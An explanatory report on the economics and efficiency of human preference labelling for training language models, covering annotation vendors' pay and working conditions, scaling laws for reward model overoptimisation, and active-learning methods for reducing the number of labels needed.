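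OpenAI used those labels to build a filter for toxic text, so they were not preference data. They still belong in any account of the cost, because a chatbot that millions of people can use needs both kinds of labeling, and companies in the same industry supply both.

Mercor was one of the first vendors to recruit highly skilled people in the United States and pay them well. It and its rivals now hire programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists as contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes many of these contractors as recent graduates, underemployed writers or employees facing layoffs. Job listings have also included roles for chefs, police sergeants, and specialists in the humour of North American teenagers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report, experts now make up 30% of participants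 on Prolific, a British data-work platform.

Workers who supply feedback do more than compare responses. Dzieza, who spoke to more than 30 workers, found people writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, and others grading the rubrics. Some had to find requests that made a model fail, and others had to write out every step of their reasoning as if they were the chatbot. On one type of project, a team of professionals pretended to work for an invented company and produced a hundred or more documents for it, so that another team could test a model on the company's problems. The revenue of a firm like Mercor is therefore a poor guide to how many comparisons its customers bought.

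### What the work pays

Typical rates are lower than the advertised rates that attract the most attention, and they vary widely between platforms that ask for the same profession. The high advertised rates include the $1,000 an hour in the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). PYMNTS also reports high rates from October 2026, when recruiters were offering $400 an hour to a civil rights attorney, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers.

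| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

These are AITraining.jobs' figures for the four weeks to 4 December 2026. Platforms hire in different countries, which explains some of the spread, but a large gap remains among roles open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. The listings may also combine senior and junior work under one label.

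It is hard to predict a worker's income from an advertised rate because the hours are so uncertain. Mercor told Dzieza that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Two-thirds of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 comes to about $16 million a week, or roughly $525 per worker. At $50 an hour, that would be ten or eleven hours of work. This is a rough average, because the number of workers dates from March at the latest and has probably changed. Individual incomes vary widely, and one playwright was making $10,000 a month.

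Pay can also fall for the same work. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project doing the same work for $16 an hour, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that the company would not recruit in those states at that rate, but that people already on the project could continue.

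Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed at Mercor said that pay fell, demands rose and time limits shrank as projects continued. One woman had eight hours to complete a task, then five, then three and a half. If such a task takes five hours but the worker records only three and a half, the effective hourly rate drops by 30%.

### Cancellations, monitoring and lawsuits

A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya joined a Mercor project, enjoyed it and began saving for an apartment. The company paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On Surge AI's platform, DataAnnotation, workers who lose their jobs may get no notice and just find an empty list of tasks.

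Much of this instability begins with the developers. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, so a vendor recruits chemists. They produce a batch of data, and everyone waits while the developer trains on it and checks the results. The developer may then ask for something slightly different that takes longer. The vendor's original quote is now too low, so it cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Or the developer may have enough data, or want only organic chemists. Several people in the industry described this pattern to Dzieza, and it follows from the technical need for fresh data discussed earlier. Vendors pass the risk on to their workers by hiring them as contractors, to whom they owe no overtime, sick pay or minimum hours.

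Mercor tracks working time with Insightful, a program that records activity on the worker's computer. The company can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. One worker, afraid of losing his place, switched Insightful off while he read instructions to appear faster, and kept working without pay when he went over the target time. If this is common, the hours vendors report understate the labour the data required.

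By March 2026, Mercor was facing three class-action lawsuits, all filed within six months. The plaintiffs argue that Mercor controls its workers so closely that they are employees. Lawyers have brought similar cases against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale AI was settling. In one complaint, a worker alleges that after accepting a project, he learned he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing access to the platform. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

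Most of the workers spoke under pseudonyms, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk, so we cannot tell from these accounts how common each problem is. The lawsuits could still raise the price of feedback. If courts decide that annotators are employees, vendors will have to pay for benefits and overtime, and perhaps for the hours annotators spend waiting for tasks.

### Why vendors run short of experts

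Mercor's network contains more than five million experts, according to Foody. In a typical week earlier in the year, 30,000 people worked, which is fewer than one in 150 of that total. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. There is no general shortage of applicants, but vendors can still be limited by supply, as Lambert describes them, because a developer wants people who have a particular skill, are available in particular weeks, and can do the task well.

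As models improve, such people become harder to find. A linguist who spent a year writing rubrics could at first submit three or four a week, each built around a question that the model got wrong. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he struggled to finish one rubric a week. If a vendor pays a fixed hourly rate, each rubric then costs three or four times as much. The project ended, and five months later he had not found another.

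Experts may also know things they are not free to sell. Mercor advertised for a startup's founder or chief technology officer who could authorise access to a large body of working code, and TechCrunch notes that some of its listings do not clearly separate a person's expertise from an employer's data. The more closely developers want training tasks to resemble real work, the more often they will run into this problem.

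The first stage of vetting is cheap. Mercor interviews applicants with an AI system, so another thousand interviews cost it little, and a contractor without tasks costs it nothing. Finding out who does good work is harder. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that strict confidentiality agreements keep contractors from using their experience to ask for better pay. They also can't easily show that experience to the next vendor, which presumably has to test them again. When a project collapses, the vendor loses the people it has just trained. A senior employee at one data company described losing a thousand at once.

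Even careful checking by professionals can leave many errors. Software developers screened the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, before its release. OpenAI later audited 138 of them and found serious faults in 59.4%. The rate across the whole set was probably lower, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed.

Annotators who secretly use AI are a particular danger because buyers are paying for human judgment. Every data company forbids it, but employees told Dzieza that they struggle constantly to keep AI-written material out. Tight deadlines make it tempting. The woman whose time limit fell to three and a half hours turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots for a question that they would fail to answer, and had another chatbot rewrite the result to sound more human. An annotator labeling preference data could similarly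 paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. The developer would then pay human rates for AI labels and unknowingly train on another model's preferences.

Some sellers may be doing this deliberately. 硅星人Pro relays reports from the Chinese market that companies have paid experts to put their names to AI-generated data. Buyers there now calculate each dataset's return on its price, train models with and without it to see whether it helps, and stop buying from suppliers whose data turn out to be poor.

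## How much does each additional judgment improve the model?

Beyond the first few thousand comparisons, each additional one usually helps less than the one before it. Aouad and colleagues give the most precise account of how quickly the benefit shrinks. They found that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, K is the divergence budget, and log is the natural logarithm. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving the policy further from its starting point doesn't help. If the policy has to stay close to its starting point, more comparisons don't help either.

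### The earlier law

The formula fills a gap in the overoptimisation result described earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised against the smaller models.

The two optimisation methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, but the selected responses still differ from its usual ones, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

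If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

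Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Longer training could not make up for the information missing from small datasets. Training four times on the same comparisons did not raise the gold score at all, while training once on four times as many raised it substantially.

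### Why the gain grows so slowly

Aouad and colleagues derived the missing relationship from a simplified model. It contains a large collection of possible responses, each with a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy has to pick a good relevant response, and the comparisons are its only information about quality.

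The main step of the proof is to count the different responses in the data, of which M comparisons include at most 2M. The data contain no information about other responses, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact quality of every response in the data could do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones, and there are at most about 2pM of those.

The best of n normal draws improves very slowly as n grows, because extreme values are so rare. About one draw in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above the average. For 4 standard deviations it is about one in 32,000, and for 5 about one in 3.5 million. In general, the best of n draws is at most about σ√(2 log n) above average. This leads to the bound

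gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The divergence budget also limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the lower of the two limits applies. The table gives the first limit for p = 1, where every response in the data is relevant to every prompt.

| Comparisons | Upper bound on the gain | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90σ | |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 0.55σ |
| 100,000 | 4.94σ | 0.49σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 0.45σ |

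A thousandfold increase in comparisons raises the bound by only 38%. At $1.30 per comparison, the price Banerjee and colleagues use, the first 1,000 would cost $1,300, and going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 would cost $1.17 million. If the actual gain followed this curve, the millionth comparison would add about 1/1,400 as much as the thousandth.

The percentage depends on p, which measures how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. With p = 0.01, the bound rises 80%, from 2.47σ at 1,000 comparisons to 4.45σ at 1,000,000. The gain is smaller at every dataset size, but extra data make more of a difference.

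Actual gains could grow even more slowly than the upper bound, so Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset that comes close to it. The dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, so a million comparisons give a complete ranking of 1,414 responses. When M and K are large, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The same holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, although averaging out the noise may take more comparisons.

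The theory also suggests setting the divergence budget to about log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can be 2.3 higher. In best-of-n sampling, that means choosing from about ten times as many responses.

### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. A small language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared 300 pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold-model score its choices reached for any number of responses.

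For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain (R² = 0.992), compared with R² values of 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M, and 0.571 for M. The experiment rules out √M and M, but it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M with the larger reward models and noise-free labels, while log M fitted slightly better with the smallest model and noisy labels.

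The log M and √(log M) curves are hard to tell apart over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. They separate only with far more data. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 74% to the rise under log M and 59% under √(log M). A developer deciding whether to buy one more batch would reach the same conclusion with either curve.

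The researchers fitted two free constants for each curve, so they tested how the gain grows, not whether its size matches the theory. The pattern still held, with R² around 0.95 or higher, when added noise changed about a third of the labels. It also held even though the gold scores for the four prompts the researchers examined weren't normally distributed. They got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with a calculation that approximates the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy.

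The dataset was enlarged by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so even the largest version covered only 1,000 prompts. The same number of comparisons from Llama 2, each with its own prompt, would cover a far wider range of requests, so an extra thousand comparisons could improve the model more there.

The theory's main limitation is that it assumes a single judge with fixed tastes. The experiment shares this limitation, because even its noisy labels were random departures from one set of scores. The formula therefore does not cover what a developer gains by recruiting different people, moving into new domains, or collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

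### What happens with human labels

On simple tasks, additional judgments may soon add little. Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 human labels per simulated-robot task to come close to the results of training on the true reward. With 1,400 labels that a program computed from the true reward, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward itself. Cao and colleagues, who used only computed labels, also found that 1,400 generally beat 700 on five such tasks. Because neither study collected 1,400 labels from people, neither shows what another 700 human judgments would add.

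Each human label probably improves the model less than a computed one. Christiano and colleagues found human labels between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the robot task. On Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 computed ones. Mistakes explain part of the difference. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) puts the human labelling error rate at 5% to 10%. An answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if it is always right, but only 0.53 bits if it is wrong 10% of the time. Random errors at that rate could therefore nearly halve the value of a label.

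The same study shows that the benefit can be unpredictable in a single task. Doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 raised the score from 40 to 100 in Breakout, left it at 19 in Pong, and lowered it from 7,800 to 5,800 in Qbert.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how a language model's performance changed with the number of human comparisons used to train it. The comparisons were of Reddit summaries and had been collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Banerjee and colleagues first trained Qwen-2.5-7B to imitate the summaries annotators had chosen, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO. They scored the model by how often an AI judge picked its summary over a reference summary that people had preferred. Each figure is an average of two runs.

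| Human comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 8,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

The first few hundred comparisons made the model much worse, and it took about 6,000 to get back to where it started. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages an ability the model already has, and that improving the ability takes more data. Two other models, which could hardly summarise at first, did not get worse. They barely improved with up to 769 comparisons and then did much better with 10,000.

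These curves start flat or fall, whereas a logarithmic curve is steepest at the start. Together with the threshold that Gao and colleagues found, they suggest that diminishing returns set in only after the first few thousand comparisons. A developer who can afford only a few hundred may see no improvement. Between 3,000 and 10,000 comparisons, each additional thousand raised Qwen's win rate by about 3 percentage points. At $1.30 per comparison, each point costs roughly $430. The last 2,000 comparisons added only one point, though two runs are too few to establish a plateau. The curve also doesn't isolate the value of the comparisons, because the model was imitating the chosen summaries as well.

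Much of a large dataset may be redundant. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) got better results with 20% of the human labels and a small model's labels for the rest than with all the human labels. However, these were single runs scored by a reward model.

### More judgments or more varied ones?

The choice of what to compare can matter as much as the number of comparisons. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that more training data improved a reward model's best-of-n choices, and that adding new prompts helped more than adding new responses to the same prompts.

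They also found that reinforcement learning improved the model's answers much less than best-of-n selection with the same reward model did. In one comparison, reinforcement learning raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3. If this is typical, a curve measured with best-of-n, like the one from Aouad and colleagues, overstates how much the finished policy will improve. Most of these benchmarks tested mathematics, science or programming, so the gap could differ for style and tone.

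A much larger test used votes from the public. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked their loss on three kinds of test:

- On answers with planted errors or irrelevant content, the loss of every model fell as a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage.
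- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the larger models improved in this way on more of the tests, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On subjective preferences, more data brought no clear improvement at any size.

According to the researchers, the third result arose because the reward models gave less weight to style as training went on, while the people and AI judges behind some of the tests favoured longer or richer answers. If so, millions of extra votes taught the models to recognise good answers without making them better at predicting what those judges preferred. Likewise, more judgments from paid annotators might not improve predictions of what users prefer.

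The source of the judgments mattered a lot even when their number stayed the same. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the same model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. It scored 84.4% with data from StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. StackExchange's mathematics forum alone gave 83.3%, so a narrow range of topics did little harm. On a test based on real users' preferences, the scores were closer together, at 62.8% for StackExchange, 55.1% for Reddit and 60.2% for Quora.

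The researchers took models already trained on the forum data and trained them further on ordinary preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The earlier training helped most with the smaller datasets, where some scores rose by more than 10%. A developer who starts from such a model may need fewer paid comparisons.

Results are mixed on whether larger reward models gain more from extra data. In *WorldPM*'s tests of mathematics and coding, more data widened the larger models' lead. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that on PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, models of all sizes improved with more data but the gap between them narrowed.

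### The value of fresh rounds

Collecting comparisons in several rounds can make the same number go further. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer moves the policy the same total distance d, but in k equal steps, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same from round to round, this adds

βd log k

to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same again. Fresh rounds reduce the damage from β, which comes largely from scoring unfamiliar responses, but do nothing about errors that are already present on familiar ones. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail if the steps became too small.

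In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 choices between responses. A much larger reward model, itself trained on human feedback, made the choices. In the basic version, the starting model wrote all the responses. A second version retrained the language model after every 25,600 choices and used it to write the next responses, and a third updated it after every 64. With the same number of choices, the second and third versions both clearly beat the basic one.

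The best version also selected the most informative pairs to compare, and with fewer than 20,000 choices it matched the basic version's result with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that this advantage will grow to a factor of 1,000, with one million choices matching what the basic version would achieve with a billion. To make that projection, they extended the basic version's curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they tested. They also simulated only one annotator, so even a tenfold saving might not carry over to a large group of people who disagree with one another.

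## Can the same result be reached with fewer human judgments?

Annotators usually compare randomly chosen pairs, and many of their answers add little to what the reward model can already predict. Active learning instead chooses the comparisons from which the model should learn most. A developer can also get more information from each answer, or use a small number of labels to estimate the rest. In experiments, several of these methods have greatly reduced the number of labels needed, though mostly with simulated annotators.

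### Choosing the most informative comparison

A typical active learning procedure has four steps:

1. Train several reward models on the comparisons collected so far. Where the data leave a question open, the models will tend to disagree.
2. Generate a pool of candidate pairs and have each model predict which output an annotator would choose.
3. Calculate how much information the answer to each pair should provide, and show the annotator the pair with the highest value.
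4. Update the models with the answer and start again.

The unpredictability of an answer, called its entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that the annotator picks the first output. If p is 50%, the answer carries 1 bit. If p is 95%, it carries about 0.29 bits on average, because the annotator will probably do what the model expects.

This seems to suggest asking about the pairs closest to 50%. But a prediction of 50% can mean that the models don't yet know what people like, or that the two outputs are equally good and people choose between them almost at random. More data can fix ignorance but not randomness. The formula that Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use therefore subtracts the randomness that the models themselves expect:

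information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction).

| Predictions for a pair | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the predictions | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model predicts 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half predict 95%, half predict 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Every model predicts 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

Some studies have ranked pairs by average entropy alone, which would put the pair with unanimous 50% predictions first. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this selects the pairs with the most random answers, which are also the hardest for people to judge. They add that uncertainty shouldn't be the only criterion. Uncertainty may be very high for behaviour that the agent's current policy would never produce, and asking people about that behaviour wastes a judgment.

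A simpler rule is to pick the pair of responses on which the models' predictions vary most. Asghari and colleagues used this rule in the experiment described earlier. They attached 100 small prediction networks to one reward model instead of training many large ones, which increased the model's size by less than 5%. The language model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the system selected the pair, out of 120 possible pairs, on which the small networks' predictions varied most. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, the most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least useful was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

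### Asking several questions at once

Choosing one pair at a time is impractical for a project with many annotators, because each choice depends on all the previous answers. It can also be slow. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) found that their computer took 36 to 146 seconds to produce each comparison in four simulated control tasks. People took only about 26 seconds to compare two robot videos in the study by Lyu and colleagues.

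Biyik and colleagues instead chose ten comparisons at a time, which took about three seconds per comparison. Part of the speed-up came from choosing among 500,000 ready-made pairs, whereas the slower method searched through all possible movements.

The ten highest-scoring pairs make a poor batch, since they may all ask nearly the same question. Finding the best batch exactly is out of the question. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten pairs from 200, and checking a million of them every second would take some 700 years. The researchers got their best results with an approximation that rewards both information and variety. For a batch of two comparisons with information scores q₁ and q₂, it uses a value proportional to

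q₁² q₂² (1 − s²),

where s measures how similar the comparisons are, from 0 to 1. Two identical comparisons have a value of zero, however informative each would be alone. At a similarity of 0.5, the pair keeps 75% of the value it would have if the comparisons were unrelated. The algorithm builds the batch by adding one comparison at a time.

This method beat five other ways of choosing a batch in four of the five tasks, while taking the ten highest-scoring questions did worst overall. Using batches still loses some information, because the later questions in a batch are chosen before the earlier ones are answered. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches, when each answer changes the model most, and increasing the size later.

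### A tournament for a fixed set of outputs

To rank a fixed set of outputs, a developer can borrow methods from sport and voting. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden true values and compared several ways of recovering them. The simulated judges could declare a tie, and they made more mistakes when two items were close in value.

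The most efficient method, Swiss InfoGain, is based on the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. It scores each possible pairing by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one item beats the other. The score is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%. A prediction near 50% gets a high score whether there is too little data on the two items or the outcome really is close to random. This may not matter much in the early rounds, because all the items start with the same rating and most close predictions reflect a lack of data.

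Swiss InfoGain estimated the true values better with about 550 comparisons than other methods did with all 4,950 possible pairs. Those methods' estimates had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. The researchers then tested budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, running 100 simulations of each method. Swiss InfoGain stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, when it found no more informative pairs. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat it.

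Borda–Copeland, which compares every pair and counts each item's wins, clearly overtook the Swiss InfoGain tournament only above 15,000 comparisons, or about three full rounds. Random pairing needed 20,000 comparisons to match Borda–Copeland. Swiss InfoGain is therefore the better choice for a developer with a tight budget, and Borda–Copeland is better for one with plenty of money.

These budgets are unusual for RLHF. With 15,000 comparisons among 100 items, each item appears in 300. In RLHF, a response may appear in only one comparison, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their methods as a way to collect better training data for a Bradley–Terry reward model, not as a replacement for it. They did not train a language model on the results.

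### Conflicting results with language models

The evidence on active selection for language models is divided. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports results as good as or better than those of standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Its new methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. This is almost the opposite of looking for pairs of similar quality, but it fits the theory mentioned earlier that a strong contrast between responses helps the policy learn. The pairs that most improve a reward model's predictions may differ from those that are best for training a policy.

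Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from actively selecting which comparisons to collect. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new comparisons from AI judges as the models changed. Their active method first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Models trained this way won no more often than those trained on randomly selected pairs, and sometimes less often, while each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

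The results may conflict partly because the researchers measured different kinds of uncertainty. A model's uncertainty about how to word an answer can be high even when people's preference is obvious, so the first step in Oh and colleagues' method may not find the gaps in what the model has learned about preferences. Asghari and colleagues measured uncertainty about the reward directly, and their tenfold saving came from frequent updates as well as better selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and they suggest that a modern model's own responses may already be varied enough for random pairs to work well.

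Active selection did help one weak model keep its general abilities. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection reduced its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score hardly changed. This stability could justify some extra computing. If each judgment came from a lawyer and cost $70, the computing cost would also matter less, provided active selection reduced the number of judgments needed.

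### When real people give the answers

Most of the evidence for these savings comes from simulated annotators. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos used a formula, and Biyik and colleagues used simulated users who never made a mistake. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) write in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that most studies of preference learning in robotics, apart from a few demonstrations, replace people with a programmed reward function to save money. They also note that such a function always answers consistently, which can make it harder to learn people's true preferences.

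Tracking uncertainty about every parameter in a neural network takes a lot of memory, since a network with a million parameters would need a table of a trillion entries. Zhou and Biyik instead track it in a much smaller set of directions, and 200 directions would need only 40,000 entries. In their main tests, which also used synthetic labels, their method needed as few comparisons as the alternatives or fewer, and it ran much faster. When they used labels from crowdworkers, however, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection.

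Biyik and colleagues also tested their approach with ten people, who each answered 150 questions about a simulated car and 150 about a robot that tosses an object into a basket. The learned driving looked safe and sensible after about 70 answers, and the tossing stabilized after about 100. The system also learned which basket each person preferred. But the study had no group that answered randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't show how many answers the question selection saved.

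Kaufmann and colleagues note that random selection was competitive in some of the early Atari and robot experiments, and they regard the choice of selection rule as an open question. Random selection may do well because the information formula assumes that people answer according to a fixed reward function with a known amount of noise, while real annotators get tired, misread things and disagree with one another. If the models' predictions differ on a pair because it is strange or confusing, the formula ranks that pair highest, but people may give an unreliable answer to it.

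### Getting more from each judgment

A choice between two responses doesn't reveal how strongly the annotator prefers one. Developers can ask the annotator, as Meta did for Llama 2, or try to infer the strength of the preference. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a reward model. Because some people are quicker than others, the method compares response times only within a group, such as the answers of a single annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order.

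Suppose an annotator makes one quick choice and one slow choice, and the reward model gives score gaps of s₁ and s₂ in favour of the chosen responses. The method assigns the observed ranking a probability of

[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)].

If the gaps are 2 for the quick choice and 0.5 for the slow one, the probability is 0.46. If the gaps are swapped, it is 0.14, so training favours a larger gap for the quick choice. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

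With simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the ordinary method to match its performance. Recorded response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of choices from 227 crowdworkers. MultiPref's annotators also rated several qualities and justified their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance.

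Using agreement between annotators worked better. Four people had judged each pair in MultiPref, and treating unanimous choices as stronger preferences raised accuracy by 3 points. The reward model matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs. This saves money for a developer who already pays several people to judge each pair, but one who normally pays a single person would need 2.8 times as many judgments, because each pair needs four.

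People can also give feedback that contains more than a choice, such as correcting an output, demonstrating a better one, or taking control when something goes wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey describes work by Ghosal and colleagues on choosing the type of feedback by how much information it is expected to provide. Demonstrations were more informative when the person was highly reliable, and comparisons were more informative when the person was less reliable. Since reliability can fall as people tire, a project might begin with demonstrations and switch to comparisons later in the session. Other researchers have mixed demanding questions with easy ones to limit effort.

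Zhu and colleagues obtain comparisons from a supervisor who takes over when a simulated car or robot makes a mistake. Their method treats the stretch of behaviour before a takeover as worse than any stretch that an equally or more attentive supervisor allowed to continue. A single takeover can therefore produce many comparisons without further questions. Supervisors often react late, so the method also uses a rough indication of how long they waited.

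### Spreading a few labels further

In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave true rewards to only 20% of a language model's attempts at a set of tasks. They linked each question to similar questions and to the model's reasoning and answers, then trained a network to pass information along those links. The network uses successes and failures on similar labelled questions to predict whether a new attempt deserves a reward. The language model then trains on both the true and predicted rewards.

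| Task and model | 20% of labels, rest discarded | 20% of labels, rest predicted | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| Ten benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B | 75.7 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Human preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 57.3 | 59.0 | 63.0 |

With Luo and colleagues' method, the larger model (3 billion parameters) reached 97.3% of its fully labelled score on the ten benchmarks, the figure they emphasise. It reached 95.6% when the researchers discarded the unlabelled attempts, so a fairer measure is the share of the loss from missing labels that the method recovers. That share is 39% for this model, 69% for the smaller one and 29% for human preferences.

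The benchmarks consist of mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. Human preferences, which came from votes on the website Chatbot Arena, are probably harder to copy from one question to another, because two people may ask almost the same question and want different kinds of answer. How labels are spread also matters. When the language model assigned rewards to the unlabelled attempts it was most confident about, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 on the benchmarks, lower than when those attempts were discarded.

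Labels can also carry over from one robotic task to another. Zhu and colleagues describe a method by Hejna and colleagues that trains a reward function on preference data from many tasks, so that it can adapt to a new one with only a few labels. The reward function might already have learned, for example, that people dislike collisions and jerky movements, leaving only the new goal to learn. The 2017 Atari experiments needed a new set of labels for each game. The method requires data from related tasks, and collecting those data is only worthwhile if the developer has many new tasks to teach. A later section covers research that applies a similar idea to new people.

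### Demonstrations or comparisons?

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to divide it between demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate, and comparisons. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested five splits, from all comparisons to all demonstrations, with budgets of up to 15,000 samples. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, following instructions, summarising and giving helpful answers.

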